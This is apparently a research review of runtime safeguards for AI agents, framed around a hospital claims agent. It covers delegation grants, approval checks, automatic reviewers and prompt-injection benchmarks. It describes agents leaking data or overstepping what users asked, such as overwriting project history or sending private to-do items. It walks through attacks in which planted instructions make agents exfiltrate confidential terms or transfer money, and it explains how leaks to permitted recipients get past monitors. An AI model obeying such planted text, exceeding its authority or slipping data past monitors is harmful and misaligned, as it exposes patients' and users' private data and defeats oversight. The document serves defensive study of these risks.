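The researchers also showed the calendar example to nine language models acting as guards. When the models judged one step at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. The guards therefore missed the problem mainly because they could not see the second run, rather than because they were unable to recognize the problem.

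It is less clear how often agents leak this way. The researchers found no such leak in 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. An early analysis had reported one, but the software had counted a chance difference in one word when the agent offered the same slots.

Many violations that span several steps are much easier to catch. In another test, Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. It exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the purpose. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of these failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit. For the hospital, counters and labels are likely to prevent far more harm than comparing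 runs would, and they are easier to build.

### Delegated authority that can only shrink

When an agent delegates part of its task, it also hands over some of its authority. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a confidential contract and has a second agent format the result. A clause hidden in the contract tells the formatter to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. The formatter might be able to reach that address. It might also create a third agent with wider access, or carry on after the user has cancelled the task.

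DelegateGuard gives each agent a grant that lists its holder, purpose, data labels, operations and recipients, along with how many more times the work may be delegated and whether the grant is still active. An agent can create a grant for a sub-agent, G_c, from its own grant, G_p, only if all of these hold:

- purpose(G_c) is the same as purpose(G_p) or a part of it
- labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p)
- operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p)
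- recipients(G_c) ⊆ recipients(G_p)
- depth(G_c) < depth(G_p)

In the contract example, the grants look like this:

| | Main agent | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Recipients | The user, internal systems | The user |

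If the main agent tries to add the outside address to the formatter's grant, the software blocks the change before the formatter starts work. As with Zheng and colleagues' leases, each step down the chain can only remove authority, so no agent can exceed the first grant.

Software outside the model also checks every action against the holder's grant and confirms that every grant above it is still active. If the clerk cancels claim 4471, all the sub-agents lose their authority at once, including one that was waiting in a queue and resumes an hour later.

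Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows with hidden instructions. In conversations between agents that all used Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. In a comparable test with scripted agents, data leaked just as rarely with a plain list of permitted recipients as with DelegateGuard. However, DelegateGuard blocked ten further actions that the list allowed. Five were by workers whose task the user had cancelled, and five sent the wrong data to a permitted recipient.

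These results depend on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, because the software enforced the grant as written. An overly narrow grant that left out permission to transmit blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

### Leaks to a permitted recipient

All nine remaining leaks in the conversation test came from one workflow, in which an agent reviews code and posts a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system like theirs could have stopped them. The proof concerns any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, recipient and chain of grants, but ignores what a message contains and how long it is:

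1. Take a recipient that is both authorised and observable, meaning that an outsider can read what arrives there. The monitor permits some harmless message to it.
2. Replace the text of that message with a secret and leave everything else unchanged.
3. The monitor receives exactly the same inputs as before, so it permits the second message too.
4. The outsider reads the secret.

Like a public comment, a letter to the insurer fits the description. The insurer is outside the hospital, may receive letters about claim 4471, and reads whatever they contain. The proof therefore covers the claims agent's most important tool.

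The second step assumes that the secret can be sent under the same labels as the harmless text. This was easy in DelegateGuard's tests against an attacker who stayed within the granted authority, because the agent declared the labels itself and could leave one out. If the records system attached the labels and software carried them along, as in CaMeL, a psychotherapy note would keep its `PSYCH` label and the monitor would refuse to send it. But reliable labels can only stop leaks of data that somebody has labelled separately, and the line about the antidepressant has the same label as the rest of the surgical notes.

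The other solution is to inspect the content. The researchers compared DelegateGuard with a monitor that blocked any message containing a planted secret. In 26 attacks, the monitor allowed no leaks and DelegateGuard allowed three. But the monitor blocked four of five harmless tasks, while DelegateGuard blocked none. The monitor blocked those four because they properly sent confidential text to the user or to an internal system.

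Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using grants for every action and adding content checks where outsiders can read the result. At the hospital, only messages to insurers and other outsiders would need the content checks, so the checks would interfere less with internal work. The researchers have left this combination to future work, so its rate of false denials is unknown.

### Handling limits lost in hand-offs

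When one agent delegates to another, it usually also sends a summary, which may contain facts that come with conditions. Suppose the claims agent's notes read, "Takes an antidepressant. For the anaesthetist only." If the agent that writes the letter receives only the first sentence, it has no reason to leave the fact out of it.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured how often models drop such conditions. They wrote 36 scenarios in seven fields, including medical administration, and had models summarise each one for another agent. A separate model then scored how well the summary preserved each condition and each fact the task needed, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

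| Model | Conditions, ordinary summary | Conditions, 25-word summary | Needed facts, 25-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

In the 25-word summaries, between 25% and 39% of the conditions disappeared completely, depending on the model, but the needed facts almost always survived. Conditions also survive less well over a longer chain. When each agent recalled only part of what it had received, the conditions' survival score fell by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek between the first hand-off and the third. Leaks did not rise steadily from one hand-off to the next, because later agents sometimes lost the private fact as well.

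The wording of a condition greatly affects whether an agent reveals private information. The researchers gave a second agent a summary containing a private fact, varied the condition attached to it, and counted how often the agent's output revealed the fact.

| Condition in the summary | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
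| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| States that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Forbids disclosing the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover only exact phrases and known variants, so they miss some paraphrases. A broader measure gave higher totals but the same pattern. Even without a hand-off, when GPT-5-mini was the only agent and received the whole conversation with its conditions intact, it revealed the private fact in 20 of 48 trials. A summary with one clear condition was safer than a full transcript.

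Wang and colleagues then compared three remedies and checked whether the second agent still completed its task.

| Remedy | Leaks, GPT-5-mini | Task success | Leaks, DeepSeek-R1-32B | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and formats meant to preserve conditions | 58 of 288 | 99.7% | 42 of 288 | 98.6% |
| Software deletes listed phrases | 0 of 288 | 99.8% | 0 of 288 | 99.7% |
| Each fact lists its permitted audiences | 0 of 48 | 100% | 0 of 48 | 100% |
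| The same, with 5% of the lists wrong | 2 of 48 | 99.0% | 3 of 48 | 97.9% |
| The same, with 30% of the lists wrong | 11 of 48 | 90.6% | 15 of 48 | 86.5% |

The zero results for deleted phrases understate leakage, because the agents sometimes revealed the same fact in other words. Two outside annotators, working independently, both identified leaks in the same 10 of 130 outputs from that test.

When correct, audience lists worked best and did not reduce task success. Lists that were too generous led to leaks, and those that were too strict withheld facts the task needed. The researchers wrote the lists from the known answers, so the result is a best case for a system that has to infer the lists from a conversation.

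The second agent received the private facts along with the lists, and only an instruction to follow the lists kept it from disclosing them. An enforcement layer could do better by removing every fact the insurer is not allowed to have before the letter-writing agent receives the summary. The hospital could fill in many of the lists from labels already in its records system. But that system would have no label for something a patient told a clerk in confidence, and conditions of that kind had the lowest survival scores in the 25-word summaries, at 0.285 for GPT-5-mini and 0.075 for DeepSeek.

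## Human approval of single actions

When an action needs human approval, the enforcement layer holds it, shows it to a designated person, and carries it out only if that person confirms it. Approval makes use of what the person knows. For example, a clerk who reads the agent's letter before it goes out may notice confidential information that isn't labeled as such.

The layer can also allow the action at once, refuse it without asking anyone, or escalate it. Escalation sends the case to someone with more authority or expertise, such as the clerk's supervisor, when the usual reviewer is not allowed to decide it. Refusal is better when nobody at the hospital could make the action lawful by approving it. For example, a clerk's approval cannot replace the patient's written authorisation for psychotherapy notes, so the layer should not ask the clerk to approve the action.

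### Which actions should wait for a person

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, classify actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. An organisation can undo a reversible action and make up for a compensable one, for instance by refunding a payment, but it cannot take back an irreversible action or its effect. They also classify actions by whether they bind anyone outside the organisation. An engineer makes these classifications in advance, so the agent cannot declare its own action harmless.

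In their design, an irreversible action runs without review if the layer finds nothing wrong with it. If some doubt remains, for example because the recorded facts only partly support a summary, the agent may continue with reversible work under observation, but an irreversible action goes to a reviewer. The six cyber agencies give stricter advice, which is to hold every irreversible action for a person. Their advice is safer for a hospital's letters, because software often cannot tell that a letter is doubtful.

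For the claims agent, the rules could look like this:

| Tool | Can the hospital undo it? | Effect outside the hospital | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_bill` | It changes no data | None | Allow for claim 4471, refuse for other claims |
| `read_record` | It changes no data, but the agent cannot unread a note | None, if the model runs inside the hospital | Allow for the surgical notes, refuse for psychotherapy notes |
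| `change_claim` | Yes, until the insurer acts on the change | Possibly a wrong payment | Approval before a draft takes effect |
| `send_to_insurer` | No | Disclosure of patient data | Approval, or escalation if the query is not routine |
| `export_records` | No, once the copy has left | Possibly a very large disclosure | Refuse |

Bhadane and colleagues' classification covers changes to records and commitments to outsiders, but not reads. Opening a file can also harm a patient, but a clerk could hardly review dozens of reads for every claim, so the grant should specify in advance which reads are allowed.

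### When the approved action is not the one that runs

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can approve an action that is no longer appropriate by the time it is carried out. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, a claims agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a payout of $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The payment now needs senior review, even though the original approval was valid.

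One system separates an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is permission to proceed now. It records the facts, rules and authority behind each approval. When one of these changes, the allowance lapses permanently, even if the old value later returns. The system checks the allowance again immediately before the action, and no new event may enter the record between that check and the action.

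Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after they were given. Their system, which rechecks approvals, held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for the other, because circumstances changed only after it had been sent. A version that never rechecked approvals let all 15 through. They acknowledge that this was an easy comparison, because an ordinary policy check at execution would have caught many of the same changes.

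An action can also do more than the reviewer approved, or happen twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid in a database. A trigger, a rule that runs automatically when data changes, then creates a notification that nobody approved. In another version, the agent requests a payment from an outside service and the reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

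Their system, EffectMatch, ties an approval to one exact result and one use:

1. **State the result.** The application lists every change that the action may leave behind. The agent cannot write this list, because it would then be approving its own work.
2. **Bind the approval.** The software ties the approval to its source, the current state of the task and a single execution. A crash does not make a used approval valid again.
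3. **Run the action provisionally.** The database carries out the command but does not yet save the result permanently. EffectMatch collects all the changes, including those that triggers made.
4. **Compare.** The software checks the actual changes against the approved ones.
5. **Save or cancel.** If they match, the database saves them. Otherwise it cancels them all, and a stored record of the decision stops later steps from treating the action as a success.

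If A is the set of approved changes and E the set of actual ones, the comparison has three possible results:

- **Exact:** the software has observed every change, and E = A.
- **Diverged:** the software has observed every change, and E ≠ A.
- **Indeterminate:** the software cannot establish that it has observed every change.

For invoice 4711, A contains only the change from "pending" to "paid", while E also contains the notification. The result is "diverged", so the invoice stays pending.

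The hospital could use this method for `change_claim`, since its own database can hold a change before saving it. A letter to an insurer is harder to handle because nobody can take it back once it is sent. If the outside service's reply gets lost, EffectMatch can only block automatic retries and later steps until somebody finds out what happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on shopping, customer-support, travel and database tasks. They wrote the approved results before each run and introduced faults such as missing rows, altered values and extra changes.

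| Tasks | Control | Correct results saved in fault-free runs | Wrong results saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 business tasks | None | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| 12 business tasks | Cancel if a tool reports an error | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| 12 business tasks | EffectMatch | 36 of 36 | 0 of 117 |
| 3 database tasks | AgentSpec rule on the command | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 |
| 3 database tasks | EffectMatch | 9 of 9 | 0 of 27 |

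The AgentSpec rule failed because it checked only the command, which was the same in every run, while triggers changed the command's result. In a separate test, it blocked all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command. When the researchers removed the single-use limit on approvals and replayed an approval, the action took effect a second time in all 20 runs.

Three live agent set-ups completed 51 of 54 runs with EffectMatch, and the other three runs succeeded after the researchers fixed how a run ends. The agents produced correct results in every live run, with or without EffectMatch, so this test shows that it can work with real agents but not how many of their mistakes it would catch. EffectMatch also enforces whatever somebody approved, so if the clerk overlooks a sentence about the antidepressant and approves the letter, the letter will be sent with that sentence in it.

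### Does a person in the loop make an agent safe?

The argument for human approval is that if every dangerous action waits for a person's decision, she can stop the ones that should not happen. This assumes that she sees the relevant facts, has time to consider them, can judge them, and sometimes says no.

Approval requests often leave out facts the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

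Zhang and colleagues tested the same problem with 38 pairs of actions. Each pair had a harmless version and one with a hidden harmful effect, and the two looked identical before execution. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, approved both actions in 8 pairs and neither in the other 30, so it let through 8 harmful actions and stopped 30 harmless ones. A human reviewer with the same information could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

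An agent's summary can also mislead the reviewer. In Bhadane and colleagues' other main example, an agent describes three recorded exceptions to an insurer's guidelines as "one material issue". A junior underwriter approves the policy from that summary, although he lacks the authority to approve cover for a property worth $8.2 million. The claims clerk should see the letter itself, its recipient and the passages it draws on, and the layer should check that she has the authority to approve it.

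Frequent requests leave people little time to review each one. In 80 of the file incidents, the user's settings approved actions automatically, and some users chose those settings to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

Developers' figures show that users rarely reject permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so these rates do not prove carelessness.

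A better test of human approval is how often people stop an action known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk responsible for patient data. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, a hospital would need much better results from its own reviewers before it could rely on their approval as a safeguard.

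### Automatic reviewers

One response is to let a second model decide most requests. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an earlier analysis by Michael and Roesner found that current systems often make users choose between approving requests repeatedly and relying on automatic review they cannot inspect.

Anthropic's auto mode applies fixed rules first and sends the remaining risky actions to a classifier model that decides whether to block each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It does not receive tool results either, which protects it from instructions hidden in documents. In the first version, a quick filter flagged suspicious actions and a slower step reconsidered them.

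OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach. When it wants to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713, and only three of the seven refusals ended with a question to the user.

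Both companies have published error rates, although their test cases differ too much to rank the products.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick filter only | 6.6% of 52 real cases of overreach | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both steps | 17% of the same cases | 0.4% |
| OpenAI | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach | About 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
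| Anthropic, August 2026 | 11% of the commands in the tester study | Not given for this test |
| Human testers | 86.4% of the same commands | Not given for this test |

The first two rows show that the slower step removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an instruction to "sort out claim 4471" does not authorise a change to the bill.

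OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the missed cases minor.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the classifier can account for little of this result. The developer Willison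 (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation.

Neither company claims that its reviewer is infallible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer. These products also check mainly for dangers in programming work, such as deleted files and stolen passwords. A classifier that never receives tool results would receive the claims agent's letter but not the notes used to write it, so it might not identify a line from a psychotherapy session. The hospital would have to label such material.

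### Where clinicians want to confirm an action

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany. Participants were generally more willing to delegate scheduling, documentation and coordination than tasks involving clinical risk or professional judgement. They wanted their organisations to specify which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval, and when a person must step in.

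Some participants wanted to check the result even for administrative work. One nurse expected automatic documentation to leave more time for patients but would still look at what the system had entered. Others thought checking would add back much of the work the agent saved, and several participants expected to remain responsible for its mistakes. One nurse worried that people would stop questioning a system because it usually works, a habit that Anthropic's figures suggest.

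The interview participants were volunteers, and they mostly described their expectations because few hospitals use such agents yet. Their distinction between administrative and clinical work is useful, but whether an action can be undone still matters. In the Australian Signals Directorate's waiting-list case, the agent was doing administrative work that it could not undo. A reply about claim 4471 is also administrative, but the medical information it discloses cannot be taken back.

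### Fewer requests, chosen better

Many developers respond to approval fatigue by asking for approval less often. OpenAI's reviewer guide, *Auto-review*, advises organisations that get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover common safe work. At the hospital, a precise grant of permission would let the agent read the bill and the surgical notes without asking, so the clerk could concentrate on letters and changes to claims.

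The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports this advice, but some or all of it may be due to testers growing tired or bored during the session rather than to the number of requests. Users also rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may look harder at one large decision than at many small ones. However, people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger.

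Requests probably have to be easier to judge as well as less frequent, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. For `send_to_insurer`, the screen could show that the letter can't be recalled and highlight any passage that the standard protocol does not cover.

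Rechecking old approvals, by contrast, sends more actions to a person. In Bhadane and colleagues' replay, the number rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. The effect depends largely on which changes cancel an approval. In a separate set of five cases with many irrelevant events, a version that reacted to any change cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while one that tracked only relevant facts cancelled none. But someone has to list those facts, and if the list omits one, an approval can stay in force after that fact changes.

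The hospital can use Anthropic's method to measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could occasionally show a clerk a test letter with a wrong recipient or a line from another patient's file, and block the letter even if she approves it. If clerks approve many of these test letters, the hospital should change the requests or the workload before it lets the agent send more letters.

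## Benchmark evidence on safety and useful work

Developers designed their own tests for most of the controls described so far. To choose between controls, a hospital would want results on the same tasks, with separate scores for harmful actions that took effect and work the agent still finished. The AgentDojo benchmark comes closest to this, and many developers now report scores on it.

### How AgentDojo works

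*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) simulates four workplaces, each with its own records, such as emails or bank transactions, and tools that read or change them. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and combines each one with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 attack cases.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office email, calendar and files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
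| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A case at the bank might run as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file.
2. The benchmark plants text in data that the agent will read. The text tells the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
3. The agent calls tools, which change the simulated bank's records.
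4. Ordinary code inspects the records and the agent's answer. One check determines whether the agent paid the bill correctly, and a separate check determines whether the attacker got the money.

Debenedetti and colleagues used code for the checks because planted text that fools the agent could also fool a language model acting as judge. They report three scores:

- **Task success without an attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
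- **Task success under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Attack success** is the share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Attack success rate misses some unauthorised actions because it counts an attack only when the agent completes everything the attacker wanted. In one attack, the goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to a stranger. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack scored 0%. The score also leaves out mistakes and overreach when there is no attacker, and none of the three scores counts false denials.

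Researchers differ on how to score an attack attempt that a control blocks. For one Slack attack, AgentDojo checks only whether the harmful call appears in the agent's history, so it would count a blocked call as a successful attack. Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand when they tested Progent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a second attack score, which treats an attack as unsuccessful if the policy denied all of its identifiable calls. *Render Before Reading* (2026) instead adds a relaxed score that also counts failed attempts. Two systems' reported attack success can therefore differ partly because their developers counted differently.

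The 2024 experiments included a simple form of tool control, in which the model chose the tools for a task before reading any outside data. Attack success against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required changing or sending something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. Hiding the other tools cannot prevent those attacks, as AgentWarden's results also suggest.

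### Scores for Progent, CaMeL, Fides and AgentSpec

No single test covers all four systems. Progent's results come from its developers' revised evaluation on AgentDojo, and *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives the exact figures for task success. CaMeL's results come from *SecureClaw* (2026), whose developers built a rival system and ran CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. Fides's results come from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted the system to agents that operate a computer through its screen. AgentSpec's column shows its developers' test on a household robot because they did not use AgentDojo.

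| | Progent | CaMeL | Fides | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 60 computer tasks | SafeAgentBench, household robot |
| Date | 2025, revised 2026 | June 2026 | January 2026 | 2025 |
| Agent's model | GPT-4o | – | – | – |
| Successful attacks or hazards, no control | 39.9% | – | – | 0% to 78.6%, by type of hazard |
| The same, with the control | 1.0% | 0% | – | 0% |
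| Task success, no control | 79.4% | – | – | 58.6% |
| Task success, with the control | 76.3% | 29.9% | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Who wrote the policies | GPT-4o, plus general rules from the researchers | – | – | The researchers |

A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero. The columns also measure different things, so they do not rank the four systems.

**Progent** has the most complete results. It lowered the agent's task success by about three percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, task success rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because the agent can return to the user's task after Progent refuses a harmful call. The researchers wrote only general rules, which allowed harmless tools that read data, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from each user's request.

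GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, and newer models resist these attacks better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent's model, attack success was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks, which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could simply change the information in it.

When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the extra work was modest. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any rule that added a malicious address. Anthropic's testers were much less reliable, rejecting only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

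On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Policies that the researchers wrote by hand, knowing which tools were safe, brought the rate to 0%.

CaMeL stopped every attack in the SecureClaw run but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. This probably understates what it can do, because its benchmark scores depend partly on how well the tools are documented. CaMeL plans before any tool has returned a result, so it needs a description of what the results will look like. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit this information, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs it for reasonable task success. A hospital could write such descriptions once for each tool.

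Fides completed 33.3% of the computer tasks on a single attempt. It completed 66.7% at least once in five attempts, but a hospital could not rely on that figure, because a failed attempt might already have sent a letter. Fides also added 29.6 times the undefended agent's use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, while CaMeL added 1.88 times that use. Fides added more because it gives its planner the full history again at every step, whereas CaMeL plans once.

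AgentSpec prevented every hazard in the robot test and reduced success on safe tasks by about four points. Its test on programming agents is more informative about false alarms. Across 25 types of risk, the agents tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run after finding them harmless, including all 24 that had been flagged for unsafe loading of stored data.

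The researchers wrote those rules from detailed descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules instead, 95.6% of the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the hazards. In a third test, on self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented lawbreaking in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented it in all eight.

### Re-tests from 2026

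SecureClaw's developers also re-ran Progent, using the same cases for every system.

| System | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

Progent did worse here than in its own developers' tests, on both attacks and ordinary tasks. This suggests that outsiders should expect little better than Progent's 1.0% and 76.3%. It does not show that the original figures were wrong, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt Progent's code and had an interest in their own system doing well.

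*Bounded Agents* (2026) compares its own system with Progent, using the same model and hand-written policies for both. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, Progent's agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Bounded Agents. The two designs are quite different but performed almost equally well with good policies, so policy quality may matter more than the choice between such systems.

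Other results suggest that AgentDojo understates how much controls reduce task success. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more dynamic tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defences kept task success above 50% on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn all those built on GPT-4o fell well below the undefended agent. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, performed best, but even its task success fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on AgentDyn. A control can have little effect on task success when tasks are predictable but reduce it substantially when the agent has to change its plan.

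### A bank test with newer models

*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of a gateway that checks an agent's calls on a separate machine. The test was set in a regulated field, using AgentDojo's simulated bank, two 2026 models and 20 attack cases per condition.

The gateway could not reduce attack success because neither model completed any of the attackers' goals even without it. With only 20 cases, though, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The models did make some harmful calls under attack, seven of which the gateway blocked, so a score of zero does not mean that a model never attempts anything harmful.

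The gateway also reduced task success without an attack from 100% to 80% for both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. One blocked payment probably had such a large effect because the 20 cases repeat a few user tasks. The exact size of the drop therefore means little, but the type of error is realistic. At the hospital, a list of approved addresses would block the first reply to a new insurer in the same way, and somebody would have to add the address before the agent could finish.

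Another defence marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. With one of the models, it raised the number of successful attacks from zero to two out of 20.

Old attacks become less useful for testing controls as models improve. If the undefended agent already resists every attack in a benchmark, the benchmark can measure only how much useful work the control prevents. In the bank test, the gateway would appear to reduce useful work without improving safety, but that conclusion would hold only if real attackers were no better than the benchmark's.

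### Ordinary work with no attacker

An agent can also disclose too much when nobody is attacking it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, which measures this in agents that work across a person's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications. Each of its 117 scenarios contains a task, a recipient and a set of items that the agent can read, some of which it must share and some of which it must withhold.

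The scenarios cover three kinds of mistake, in which the agent may include private items next to the ones it needs, respond to a vague request by sending everything, or send something to the wrong sort of recipient. Goel and Gurevych took the idea from contextual integrity, a theory that judges privacy by whether information flows as people expect in a given setting. For example, a medical appointment may be fine to mention to a spouse but not to a manager.

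Fifteen models received the contents of the applications as text, and each was scored on what it sent. On average, the models included everything they had to share in 68.8% of scenarios and leaked something in 67.9%. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Shared the required items | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
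| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last column divides the leak rate L by the share of scenarios the model did not refuse, giving L / (1 − R). Without this correction, GPT-5.4's leak rate is only slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, but it is low partly because GPT-5.4 refused some scenarios.

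Goel and Gurevych also had agents operate the applications themselves. In one scenario, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague a status update with what remained. The agent sent the colleague all 12 items, including reminders about a plumber and a vet. The benchmark counts this as a leak, though a literal reader might say that the agent did what the user asked. The researchers acknowledge that such judgements vary between organisations and cultures.

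The leak rates are much higher than a hospital should expect in ordinary work, because an automatic search generated the scenarios by keeping those in which other models had leaked. The rates are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often leaks will occur.

The same study tested a filter outside the agent. A separate model, which did not know the task, removed unsuitable items from each draft before it was sent. Across three agents, leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of scenarios in which the message included all the required items also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter removed between one and two items from each draft, often including ones the recipient needed.

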